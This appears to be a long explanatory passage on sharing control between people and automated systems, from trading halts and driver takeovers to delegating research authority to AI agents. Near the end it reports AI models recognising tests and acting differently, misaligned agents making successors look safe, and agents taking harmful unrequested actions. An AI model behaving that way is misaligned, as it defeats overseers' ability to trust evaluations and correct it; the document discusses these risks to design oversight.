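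In the FTSE 100, an index of the largest UK companies, traders raced each other to trade the average share 537 times a day, or about once a minute. The winner most commonly beat the next trader by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the loser's message had reached the exchange first, but small random delays in the exchange's computers put the winner's ahead. Races accounted for 22% of trading volume in these shares, and six firms won 82% of the races.

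The average race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races are worth around $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. They put the cost to other traders at about 0.005% of the value of what they trade, or 50p on £10,000. They calculate that ending the races would reduce the cost of trading, measured by the gap between buying and selling prices, by 17%. The researchers extrapolated these figures from one exchange in 2015 and did not observe a market that switched to batch auctions. They also point out that computerised trading as a whole has made trading cheaper. Batch auctions would remove only the reward for being microseconds faster, not computerised trading itself.

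### Delaying orders

Some exchanges use a fixed delay instead. The American exchange IEX holds incoming orders for 350 microseconds. If an exchange delays every message equally, they still arrive in the same sequence. Ana's order would arrive after 450 microseconds, the dealer's cancellation after 453 and Ben's order after 455, so Ana would still win. IEX's delay works because it gives the exchange time to update certain prices before a fast trader can exploit them.

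Another kind of delay applies only to orders that would accept an existing offer. Ana's order would then arrive after 450 microseconds and the dealer's cancellation after 103, so the dealer would cancel in time. However, the dealer could also withdraw the offer from an ordinary investor who had seen the price and wanted to buy. The delay would protect the dealer partly at the investor's expense, because the investor could no longer rely on the displayed price.

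Supporters reply that dealers who lose less to fast traders can offer everyone better prices. Whether investors gain overall depends on which effect is larger. In 2020 the SEC rejected a four-millisecond delay of this kind proposed by the exchange Cboe EDGA, because the exchange had not shown that the delay would be fair to traders. A batch auction avoids this problem because buyers and sellers face the same deadline.

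### Halts that cause a rush

Traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it starts, which makes the halt more likely. This seems to have happened in China in January 2016. A new rule stopped share trading for 15 minutes if a leading index moved by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7%. On 4 January, the rule's first day, the index fell past both limits. On 7 January, it did so again within half an hour of the opening, and regulators suspended the rule that evening.

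China's rule probably made the rush to sell worse. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would stop trading until the next day, so anyone who might need cash had a reason to sell at once. The American market-wide rule has wider gaps. It halts trading for 15 minutes after falls of 7% and 13%, and for the rest of the day after a fall of 20%. In March 2020, the S&P 500 triggered the 7% halt on four days but never reached the 13% threshold. Investors were also worried about China's economy and currency in January 2016, so the rule was not the only reason for the falls there. The comparison still suggests leaving plenty of room between the triggers for a brief halt and a long one.

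When one market halts, trading can also move to another that stays open. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, noted that traders who exploit price differences between markets spread the disruption of the Flash Crash to other venues within minutes. CME Group argued in a letter to the SEC that markets needed consistent circuit-breaker rules. The five-minute halts for individual shares partly meet this need because they apply on every US exchange at once. But halting trading everywhere leaves no market open for someone who urgently needs to sell, which is a reason to keep the halt short.

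### Pauses in markets of AI agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) expect similar problems where AI agents trade with one another. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, they predict "high-frequency negotiation", in which personal AI assistants bargain faster and faster to get their users better deals. A crash among the agents could then spill over into the rest of the economy.

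Tomašev and colleagues propose oversight in layers. Automated monitors would watch the market and flag suspicious activity. Other software could then place a temporary hold on an account or transaction while it gathered evidence, and human experts would judge only the most difficult or serious cases. A later paper by much the same team, *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), adds circuit breakers with several levels, from rate limits and higher transaction costs to a pause of the whole system, with a review before it restarts. Nobody has tested these proposals on a large market of agents, but most of the measures are simple enough to try on the packaging company.

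A price band would have stopped the company's original error, when the purchasing agent mistook a change of units for a hundredfold discount. If the agent had to hold any order priced at less than half or more than double the previous day's price, it would have held the first order. The manager would have found one question in the morning instead of a day's worth of orders.

A rate limit is better at containing mistakes that look normal, such as buying too many boxes at the usual price. Knight's case suggests limiting the money at risk as well as the number of orders, since one order can be very large. The limit should also apply to the company as a whole. Otherwise, a company with ten agents that may each spend $1,000 an hour can spend $10,000 an hour, and a dishonest trader could register hundreds of agents under false names. Tomašev and colleagues suggest linking agents' accounts to verified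 people as a defence against users who claim more than their share of a common resource. The same checks would make rate limits harder to evade.

Cooling-off periods are riskier for sellers when the buyer is an agent rather than a person. A right to cancel within a day protects a shopper who bought in haste. But an agent that watches prices all day could order 1,000 boxes at $1, cancel if another supplier drops to 95 cents, and keep the order if prices rise. The supplier would then be like the dealer with the outdated offer. A pause before the purchase is fairer because it can leave both sides free to withdraw until the buyer confirms.

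Batching suits purchases where speed adds little value, and it would reduce the large advantage that the first proposal had in Microsoft's simulated market. The interval has to be longer than the slowest seller the buyer wants to include takes to respond. Ten seconds might be enough for competing AI agents, but a small firm where a person answers messages might need an hour. Waiting an hour makes almost no difference to a company that orders boxes a week ahead.

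Slowing a system down gives people time to correct a bad rule, but does not correct it. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) describes simulated markets in which AI sellers undercut one another in a destructive price spiral. For example, if a box costs 80 cents to make and initially sells for $1, and sellers take turns undercutting the lowest price by 1%, the price falls below cost after 23 cuts. At one cut a second, this takes 23 seconds, and a five-second pause only extends it to 28. At one cut a day, managers have more than three weeks to notice and change the rule. The remedy in *Agent Bazaar* was to add firms that refused to go below a price floor set above their unit cost. A floor works without anyone watching, but sellers who agree on one that is too high can use it to overcharge buyers.

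### Making use of the time

A pause should be long enough for whoever has to respond to react. Five seconds may have been enough for the E-mini because trading programs and their operators were ready to place orders. A five-second pause would be useless to the purchasing manager, who looks at the orders once a day. The agent would have to hold a suspicious order until the manager answered, and the company would need someone else to answer when the manager was away. Whoever answers also needs the authority and the information to act. Knight's staff had 89 minutes between the first email and the market opening, but nobody was responsible for reading the emails.

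The system also needs a safe state to stop in. The E-mini market had one, since traders could still change their orders but no trades took place. Firms that stopped trading shares that afternoon were less safe, because they did not know which of their trades the exchanges would cancel. If an exchange cancelled a firm's purchase but not the matching sale, the firm would owe shares it did not have. A purchasing agent can have a similar problem if it stops after booking a lorry but before buying the boxes it was meant to carry. The agent should therefore finish or cancel linked orders together, and the company should decide in advance which it prefers.

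Finally, the pause has to cover close substitutes. If one marketplace blocks the purchasing agent, the agent may buy the same boxes on another. A spending limit at the company's bank would cover both marketplaces, but it would miss purchases on credit. The company could close that gap by requiring every supplier to get a confirmation code before shipping and preventing the agent from issuing codes while its orders are on hold.

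## How can people and machines share control when seconds matter?

A purchasing agent can hold an order until the manager answers, but a car at motorway speed can't simply stop and wait for its driver. When there are only seconds to act, designers have to decide beforehand which decisions the person will make and which the machine will make. The basic rule is to give each decision to whichever will make it best in the time available. A person who needs 40 seconds to notice a problem, understand it and act can't help if the deadline is 30 seconds away, however good their judgement.

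If control has to pass between a person and a machine, designers should plan the transfer around the slower of the two. Usually that means the machine has to keep things safe until the person is ready.

### The 30-minute rule in nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators allow people far more than a few seconds to respond. In *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for its inspectors, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects safety systems to start automatically if a fault could become dangerous in less than about 30 minutes, and then to keep the plant safe for about 30 minutes without human help.

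The association of western European nuclear regulators wants reactor safety systems to start without operator action in the first 30 minutes after an event begins, and asks plants to justify any exception. ONR instead starts counting when operators receive a signal that the plant needs protection. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes as an example of a minimum for actions in the control room, and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant.

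If that signal arrives one minute into a fault, the safety analysis can't rely on operators to act before minute 31. If they then need ten minutes to open a valve, the automatic system has to handle the fault without them for 41 minutes. If they need 45 minutes to understand the fault before opening the valve, that rises to 56 minutes.

According to ONR, the 30-minute rule exists because people are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault begins, when they are under stress and facing many alarms. The figure does not come from measurements of how long operators take. To meet the rule, designers must build systems large enough to give operators time to think, for example with more cooling water.

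Operators may still act sooner to start a safety system before it starts automatically or to restore one that has failed, but they should not be able to switch off or weaken a system that is responding correctly. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators cut back the emergency cooling within minutes because they misread the state of the reactor.

The time a person needs to respond depends largely on how much they have to work out, so simple tasks may need much less. ONR gives the example of a crane driver, who is already watching the load and can respond to any fault by stopping the crane.

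### Collision avoidance in the last few seconds

A pilot may have no time to think. Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force, describes a student F-16 pilot who lost consciousness under high g-forces and was less than four seconds from hitting the ground. The aircraft rolled upright by itself, climbed and levelled off.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System can take control of an aircraft from its pilot. Doby (2014), in *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*, explains that the system compares the aircraft's position and velocity with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts an imminent crash, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up without waiting for the pilot's approval, since the wait could use up the remaining time.

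The system leaves control with the pilot for as long as possible. According to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, preventing unnecessary warnings takes priority over recovering the aircraft. Fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, so a system that kept interrupting them could itself be dangerous, and they might turn it off. Defence Blog notes that pilots can also override the system.

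The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014, and it saved two pilots within four months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Defence Blog later reported that the total had reached ten. These counts don't give a success rate, but an unconscious pilot four seconds from impact would almost certainly have died without the system.

### From the alarm to safe driving

An automated car can often alert the driver before it needs help, but the driver may be reading or watching a film. To take over, the driver has to notice the alert, understand the situation, choose a response, return their hands and feet to the controls, and steer or brake.

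*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time was the time from a request or critical event until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The table shows how some conditions changed the average within the same study.

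| Condition | Change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 seconds |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 seconds |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 second |
| Alarm with sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal alone | −1.41 seconds |

The results for closed eyes and for types of alarm come from five or fewer studies each.

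Drivers take over more slowly when they are given more time, and the slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. This is partly because they check their mirrors and adjust their seat first, so a short takeover time is not necessarily good. In some of the studies, drivers who had little time responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

A driver can also start using the controls before regaining awareness of the traffic, for example by turning the wheel within three seconds without knowing whether there is a lorry in the next lane. According to one earlier review cited by Zhang and colleagues, less than seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver to take over successfully. According to another they cite, ten seconds is adequate.

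Safety depends more on the slowest drivers than on the average one. Suppose takeover times average three seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. About 9% of drivers would then need more than five seconds, 2% would need more than seven, and 0.3% would need more than ten. In a million takeovers, about 2,700 would take more than ten seconds.

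Real takeover times may have an even longer tail, because the studies' averages left out drivers who never responded. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and people may react differently when a crash could hurt them. Zhang and colleagues say their results can't establish how much time is safe.

### A ten-second transition on the motorway

Regulators still have to choose how much time a driver gets to take back control. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing directions of traffic. The driver may do other things while the system drives, but has to stay available. The regulation sets out what the car must do when the driver has to take over again.

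| Time since the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Keeps driving, signals with a light and with sound or vibration, and turns off entertainment on its screens |
| By 4 seconds | Makes the warning stronger and includes vibration or another physical signal |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts to stop by itself if the driver has not responded |

The car normally brakes no harder than 4 metres per second squared during this stop. At 130 km/h, it travels 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 while braking at that rate. If it can't drive itself beyond a particular motorway exit, it therefore has to ask the driver to take over at least 524 metres before the exit. A system may drive faster than 60 km/h only if it can change lanes to reach a safer stopping place, such as the hard shoulder.

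The ten seconds don't apply to every danger. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve by itself, and it may keep control until the danger has passed. After a severe failure, it may begin stopping immediately.

Under the regulation, holding the wheel during a takeover request switches the system off only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. The driver can also take over by actively steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. Checking where a driver is looking is better than checking only their hands, but it can't show whether they understand what they see.

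The car also has to monitor the driver before it needs help. It checks for at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the past 30 seconds. If it doesn't detect them, it warns the driver, and within 15 seconds it signals them to take over. This keeps the driver's reaction lag from growing unnoticed, for example if they fall asleep.

The United Nations lists 57 parties to the regulation, which has been in force since January 2021. Newer rules would allow cars that never need a driver to take over. A UN forum approved them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) says that such systems must drive at least as well as a competent person. A notice from the United Nations (2026),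 dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The rules will take effect unless more than a fifth do.

### Automation and loss of practice

An alert driver can still be out of practice. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to people. The operator then mostly watches a machine do routine work but has to take over when something unusual goes wrong.

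A takeover may demand more skill than normal operation, because something has already gone wrong. The operator may also have missed the early signs of trouble, since people find it hard to keep watching a system where little happens. As automation becomes more reliable, operators get less practice between failures and need more training.

Automation may still be worthwhile even if drivers lose practice. Suppose better software reduces a driver's takeovers from 20 a year to two, and the loss of practice triples the chance of mishandling each one. The expected number of mishandled takeovers still falls by 70%. But the driver is less prepared for each emergency, and a designer who assumes the driver's skills haven't changed will allow too little time for the takeover.

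Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impractical. The European nuclear standard requires operators to rehearse in a full simulator any action they may have to take in the first 30 minutes. Zhang and colleagues recommend training drivers instead of inventing more kinds of alarm. They found that people were a second faster at their second takeover, which suggests that even brief practice helps, although this doesn't show how quickly skills fade over months or years.

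### Asking, waiting and taking a decision back

In less urgent cases, control can pass between person and machine more than once. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) studied this with software assistants that helped a research group arrange meetings, presentations and meals. The group used the assistants for more than six months.

At first, an assistant that asked its user for a decision waited indefinitely, even while colleagues sat in a meeting room. The researchers then set the assistants to decide on their own after five minutes. One cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

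Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed time limit with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of who gets the decision, for how long, and what to do if they don't answer. In their notation, H(5)A means the human has five minutes to decide before the agent does. D stands for an action that gains time, such as postponing a meeting. HDHA would mean asking the human, postponing the meeting, giving the human more time, and then letting the agent decide.

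The value of a decision is its expected quality minus the cost of the delay. If the chance that the person will answer in the next minute is always p, the agent should keep waiting as long as

p × (Q_H − Q_A) > the cost of waiting another minute,

where Q_H is the expected quality of the human's decision and Q_A that of the agent's.

Suppose a lorry brings the packaging company a load of boxes that seem slightly too light, and someone has to decide whether to accept them. On average, the manager's decision is worth $100 to the company and the purchasing agent's is worth $40. Other lorries start to queue, so a delay of t minutes costs 0.2t² dollars, which is $5 after five minutes and $45 after 15. The table gives the average value of different plans, depending on how quickly the manager tends to answer.

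| Agent's plan | Manager answers in 10 minutes on average | Manager answers in 60 minutes on average |
|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | $40.00 | $40.00 |
| Ask and wait up to 2.5 minutes | $52.20 | $41.20 |
| Ask and wait up to 5 minutes | $60.00 | $40.10 |
| Ask and wait up to 15 minutes | $68.90 | $15.10 |
| Ask and wait for as long as it takes | $60.00 | −$1,340 |

The best limit is 15 minutes for the faster manager and 2.5 minutes for the slower one. A fixed 15-minute limit would work well when the manager is at a desk but badly when the manager is travelling. Scerri and colleagues found that their users took five minutes on average to answer at a workstation and an hour on a handheld device, and about two days to decide whether to give a presentation.

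The agent can also pay to delay the decision. Suppose the faster manager hasn't answered after 15 minutes, and the lorry can move aside for $10 so that the others can unload. If this resets the cost of waiting to zero, the agent can wait up to another 15 minutes before deciding, which raises the plan's average value from $68.90 to $73.10.

The same reset would not be worth $10 with the slower manager, who probably still wouldn't answer in time. But if the lorry could return the next morning for $30, and the manager would certainly have answered by then, the decision would be worth $70. One long delay can be better than many short ones, as the assistant that postponed a meeting almost 50 times also showed.

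Scerri and colleagues proved that no single strategy is best in every situation. If the harm from waiting grows at a steady rate and the chance of an answer stays the same, an agent that was right to ask should wait indefinitely, because the comparison between waiting and acting never changes. A time limit makes sense when each minute of delay does more harm than the last or an answer becomes less likely, for instance because the manager's backlog of reviews is growing.

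The calculation depends on the agent judging its own ability correctly. If it believed its decisions were worth $80 instead of $40, it would stop waiting for the faster manager after five minutes, and the average value would fall from $68.90 to $60. Averages can also hide a rare but disastrous mistake. Scerri and colleagues therefore let users forbid certain actions, so that an assistant could not take them however long the user was silent.

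### When the language model is too slow

Sometimes the person has to wait for the machine. Researchers often study this with *Overcooked*, a video game in which players share a kitchen and must prepare dishes before orders expire. *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (2025) uses a version that advances one step every quarter of a second. If a language model needs five seconds to choose a move, 20 steps pass before it acts. By then, its human partner may have picked up the tomato it was planning to chop.

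A simple program can move quickly enough but may not understand what its partner wants. *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination* (2023) gives the example of a player who says that a soup order is about to expire, meaning that the soup should be finished. The paper's agent uses a large language model to interpret the player's words, a smaller model to choose the next task, and a fast program to control each movement. In tests with people, this agent cooperated better and responded faster than agents that relied on only the large or only the small model.

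Later designs also separate fast control from slow planning. *Towards Real-time Adaptation of Embodied Agent in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) compares this to how people use quick intuition for routine choices and slower reasoning for difficult ones. A small monitor in its agent checks several times a second whether the plan still fits the situation, and triggers slower reasoning only when the plan doesn't fit. The 2025 agent follows rules written as computer code while a language model infers its partner's intentions and revises the rules in the background. It outperformed standard language-model agents in games with both people and programs.

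These experiments took place in small virtual kitchens, where a mistake loses a few points. Faster models may also have reduced the advantage of dividing the work. But any planner, however fast, has to produce plans that stay useful until it can replace them. If planning takes five seconds and the kitchen changes every two, an instruction to pick up a particular tomato will often be out of date, but a rule such as "if your partner takes the tomato, fetch a plate" would still work.

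The fast controller also needs a safe action for situations the plan doesn't cover. In a game, it could step out of its partner's way until new instructions arrive. A robot in a real kitchen might have to put down a hot pan first, so its designers would need to make sure it could do this without waiting for the planner.

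## How does trust build up, and how should authority follow it?

A driver may have only seconds to take over from an automated car, but people take weeks or months to decide how much to rely on a machine. What they see in that time can mislead them, because a fast machine can finish thousands of tasks before its user has looked closely at ten, and its speed can change how good its work seems.

### Do people trust fast answers?

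*Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies in which people trusted slow algorithms less than fast ones. In two of the studies, participants imagined that they had to predict students' success or a product's sales. They read that a colleague or an algorithm had made a prediction quickly or slowly (for example, "immediately" or "after a long pause"), and rated its accuracy. They rated slow predictions as more accurate than fast ones when they came from a colleague, but less accurate when they came from an algorithm.

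A further study, with 486 participants, suggests why. About 80% thought predicting sales was difficult for a person, and a similar share thought it was easy for an algorithm. Participants took slowness as a sign of effort in both cases, but associated effort with accuracy only in people. The table shows their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Who made the prediction | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
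| Colleague | 3.34 | 4.85 |
| Algorithm | 4.91 | 4.69 |

Speed had a much smaller effect for algorithms, but the effect grew as people saw more predictions. In another study, 236 people judged an algorithm's predictions for 12 football matches. People told that the algorithm was slow rated its first prediction 0.44 points lower than people told that it was fast, and its last prediction 0.78 points lower. None of the matches had been played yet, so trust in the slow algorithm fell without any evidence that it was wrong.

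Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, found that people made better use of an algorithm's advice when it responded slowly. Park (2020), in *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, describes the experiments, in which participants did simple visual recognition tasks with the algorithm's advice. When the algorithm was slow, they followed good advice more often and bad advice somewhat less often. In interviews, they said they had often used the wait to think about their own estimate and compare it with the algorithm's.

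The two results are compatible because the researchers measured different things. Efendić and colleagues mostly asked participants how accurate a prediction seemed, while Park and colleagues tested whether people could tell good advice from bad. Park's participants also had to sit through the delay, which gave them time to think that they wouldn't have gained from just reading the words "after a long pause".

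The type of task may matter too. When Efendić and colleagues told people that a prediction was difficult because little information was available, slow predictions seemed more accurate to them than fast ones. People may likewise expect visual recognition to be difficult for computers, and take slowness as a sign of care. But then slowness would make them trust a bad algorithm more as well, so the extra time people had to think explains Park's results better.

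A delay can also make answers seem better without improving them. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people use GPT-4o for writing or advice, and made them wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for each answer to begin. Those who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited longer did.

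In everyday use, the way an answer appears seems to matter more than the wait. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied a French government website where visitors compare anonymous answers from two chatbots. When a model had already answered the same question, the site randomly either generated a new answer, which appeared gradually, or showed the old one all at once. Among votes that picked a winner, the same text won 57% of the time when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters also called it incorrect more often when it appeared at once.

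When answers appeared gradually, longer waits did not detectably increase votes, but each doubling of the wait made visitors 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question. Adding a delay is therefore a poor way to earn trust. The purchasing manager could better use the time to write down a fair price before seeing the agent's recommendation.

### Cooperating with a supposed machine

Trust also depends on whether people think they are dealing with a machine. In *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 people played 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against each of three opponents, with the same payoffs as the packaging company and its supplier. The researchers told them the opponents were a person, a rule-based program and a language model, but all three were GPT-4 Turbo.

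Participants cooperated 54% of the time with the supposed person and about 48% of the time with each supposed machine. They also decided faster against machines, spending 18% less time on the "program" and 12% less on the "language model". Quick decisions might reduce cooperation by leaving less time to consider how the opponent will react. But people who care less about an opponent may both decide faster and cooperate less, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. Men accounted for most of the difference in cooperation, although with only 15 men and 15 women this could easily change in a larger sample.

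In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 2,000 participants to look for ways to close this gap. Groups of four played 20 rounds in which each player decided how many tokens to put into a shared pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally, so a player got back only 0.4 of each token they put in, but everyone gained if all contributed. All the players were people, but the researchers told some groups that their partners were machines, so any difference between the groups came from what players believed about their partners, not from how machines play.

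| What players could do between rounds | How much less they gave to supposed machines (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| See only the group's total | 2.4 to 4.0 tokens |
| See each player's contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 tokens |
| See contributions and reward players | 2.2 to 5.9 tokens |
| See contributions and punish players | 1.0 to 4.2 tokens |
| See contributions and reward or punish players | −1.5 to 2.3 tokens |

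Rewards and punishments each raised contributions, but only the combination left no clear gap between contributions with supposed machines and with people. A gap of up to about two tokens could still remain. The combination raised contributions with supposed machines by 1.8 tokens compared with rewards or punishments alone, but made no clear difference with people.

Makovi and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. When only rewards were available, players who received two or three rewards from supposed machines tended to contribute less in the next round, as if testing how little they could give and still earn rewards. This stopped when players could also punish, even though they used only about 4% of their chances to punish supposed machines. The packaging company could give its agent similar tools by letting it pay early for sound boxes and withhold the next order after thin ones.

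### What a clean record proves

A record of good work is better evidence than speed or a label. But a machine can build a long record so quickly that it seems to prove more than it does. If an agent has the same independent chance p of failing at each task, the chance that it completes n tasks without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

This drops below 5% when np is more than about 3. A clean record of n tasks therefore supports, with 95% confidence, an upper limit on the failure rate of about

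3/n.

After 3,000 clean actions, the limit is 0.1%. The purchasing agent, which acts once a second, can reach this in 50 minutes. But at that pace, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 86 failures a day. A clean record that lasts T days in normal use leaves room for an average of up to

3D/T

failures in the next D days, whatever the agent's speed. After one clean week, the limit for the following week is three failures, both for an agent that acts every second and for one that acts every hour. The faster agent has a longer record, but it also has more chances to fail.

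The company would need three years without a failure to bring the limit down to one failure a year. It could instead test the agent on three times as many cases as it will handle in a year, and a machine's speed can help with that. A single failure in the record raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

These limits hold only if future tasks resemble past ones. If all 3,000 actions involved the same three suppliers, and the agent's mistakes depend on how a supplier writes its prices, then the company has only three independent trials, and the limit is 63%. Or if 1% of next year's actions are of a kind the agent has never handled, it might fail at all of them, which would raise the overall limit from 0.1% to about 1.1%.

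Some failures also take time to appear. If poor glue gives way after 90 days, an agent that has been buying boxes for 30 days can have 2.6 million actions with no visible failure, because none is old enough for the glue to have failed. Only actions at least 90 days old should count toward trust in the agent.

Short tasks are a further problem because they give an agent little time to make a mistake. An agent that makes one mistake an hour on average will complete about 99% of 45-second tasks without a mistake, but only about one in 3,000 eight-hour tasks. Coding agents' records contain far more short tasks than long ones. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that its coding agent, Claude Code, worked for a median of about 45 seconds at a time in early 2026. *SWE-chat* (2026), which studied real users' sessions,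 found that one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 55 minutes.

An AI system may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Pistillo and colleagues note that AI models are getting better at recognising tests, and that standard tests failed to distinguish models in normal use from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned. More tests of the same kind would not solve this.

### How users' habits change with experience

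People give agents more freedom as they get used to them. According to The Decoder, new Claude Code users let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to beginners approving each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. People who distrust the agent may also stop using it, which would leave a more trusting group of experienced users.

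Users who rarely interrupt an automated system are not necessarily satisfied with its work. In *SWE-chat*, users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns but corrected or objected to its work after roughly 46% of prompts. Correcting a mistake afterwards is enough when it is easy to fix, as with a badly written paragraph, but not when the damage may be permanent, as with a deleted database.

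Manual approval may not prevent such damage either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to take an individual action. In a test with 1,053 paid professionals, the researchers replaced one routine request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of participants rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with approval fatigue.

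Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught six that it missed, so having a person review every command as well would have raised the total to only 89.6%. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less reason to be careful than real users because they were not working on their own projects. Still, the results suggest that people should focus on something other than individual commands. When Claude Code presented a plan, users rejected it 39% of the time, often perhaps for reasons unrelated to safety, but they were evidently considering the plans carefully.

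### From doing the work to making the decisions

AI laboratories are transferring authority over their own research to agents. Pistillo and colleagues divide this process into execution, review and decision-making. Agents now do most of the execution and review, while people still make the main decisions.

To measure the transfer, researchers use a scale of six automation levels, from AL0 to AL5. These four show the range:

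| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| AL0 | People work without AI |
| AL3, "AI collaborates" | Agents do large parts of a task under close human direction |
| AL4, "AI leads" | Agents complete most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve |
| AL5 | Agents work fully autonomously |

Anthropic estimates that more than 90% of its AI research and development is at AL3 or above. The share that AI leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, although Anthropic reported no fully autonomous work in any category it measured. Six months is a short time to discover slow failures. For example, a poor choice of training data may cause no visible trouble until the next model is in use.

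An average can also hide where people have stopped taking part. Suppose a laboratory has ten research projects with ten tasks each, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks. It might lead two or three tasks in every project, or every task in two projects and six tasks elsewhere. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report levels for each type of task and identify projects in which AI leads every task. They also want to know how much computing power agents can use without approval, since an agent free to choose its experiments can do little without the computing power to run them.

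Before a laboratory lets agents make decisions, it needs evidence that they can do so safely. But agents already help create the tests for new models and summarise the results. If those agents are misaligned, they could make a misaligned successor look safe, and that successor could then do the same for the next model. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle". At least some of the evidence for giving agents more authority should therefore come from people, or from tests that the agents didn't design and can't alter.

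One safeguard is to name decisions that people will not delegate, however capable agents become. Pistillo and colleagues' examples include approving large training runs, deploying a model inside the company, shutting agents down and weakening oversight of agents. Anthropic is considering whether to require human approval for certain decisions but has not said which ones.

Pistillo and colleagues also suggest using planted flaws to test whether people approve agents' proposals for these decisions without checking them. They want companies to report any case in which an agent made a decision reserved for people.

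### When should an agent get more authority?

A company can base each transfer of authority on evidence, elapsed time or how easily it could undo a mistake. None of these is enough alone, as the example of the purchasing agent shows.

| Condition | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 3,000 varied test orders without a failure | Slow failures and situations outside the tests |
| Elapsed time | 90 days of normal use | Rare failures, or anything the agent did not encounter |
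| Reversibility | The company can cancel the order | Many small mistakes, or a mistake that nobody notices in time |

Evidence can accumulate within an hour, but a waiting period gives slow failures time to appear and people time to learn how the agent behaves. The wait provides little evidence if the agent is idle or handles only easy orders. And if developers replace the model every two and a half months, no version will complete a six-month trial. The company then has to decide how much of the old model's record applies to the new one. It could at least test the new version on every case the old one got wrong.

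Reversibility matters most before the agent has a long record, because it limits the harm from mistakes. The company could let the agent place small orders from the first day, provided they ship late enough for the manager to review and cancel them. It could require both the clean tests and the 90 days before allowing orders that ship immediately, and always reserve yearly contracts for the manager.

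*Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that combines a user's record of approvals with fixed limits. In a test with a simulated user who had approved 95% of its earlier requests, the agent stopped asking for approval of low-risk plans. It still had to ask about security-sensitive files, whatever the user had approved before. These limits matter because a user may approve most requests only out of fatigue.

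### The cost of moving slowly and the difficulty of going back

Withholding authority also has drawbacks. According to Anthropic, business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code submissions, although more productive programmers may be more likely to choose it. Strict checks can reduce safety if people get around them. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that skips permission requests. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. If human approval catches few harmful actions, keeping it for another year mostly adds delay.

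This argument is strongest for routine actions, where a company can compare people and software on thousands of cases. It is weaker for rare decisions, such as whether to release a model, because there are too few of them to build a useful record and one mistake could do great harm. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

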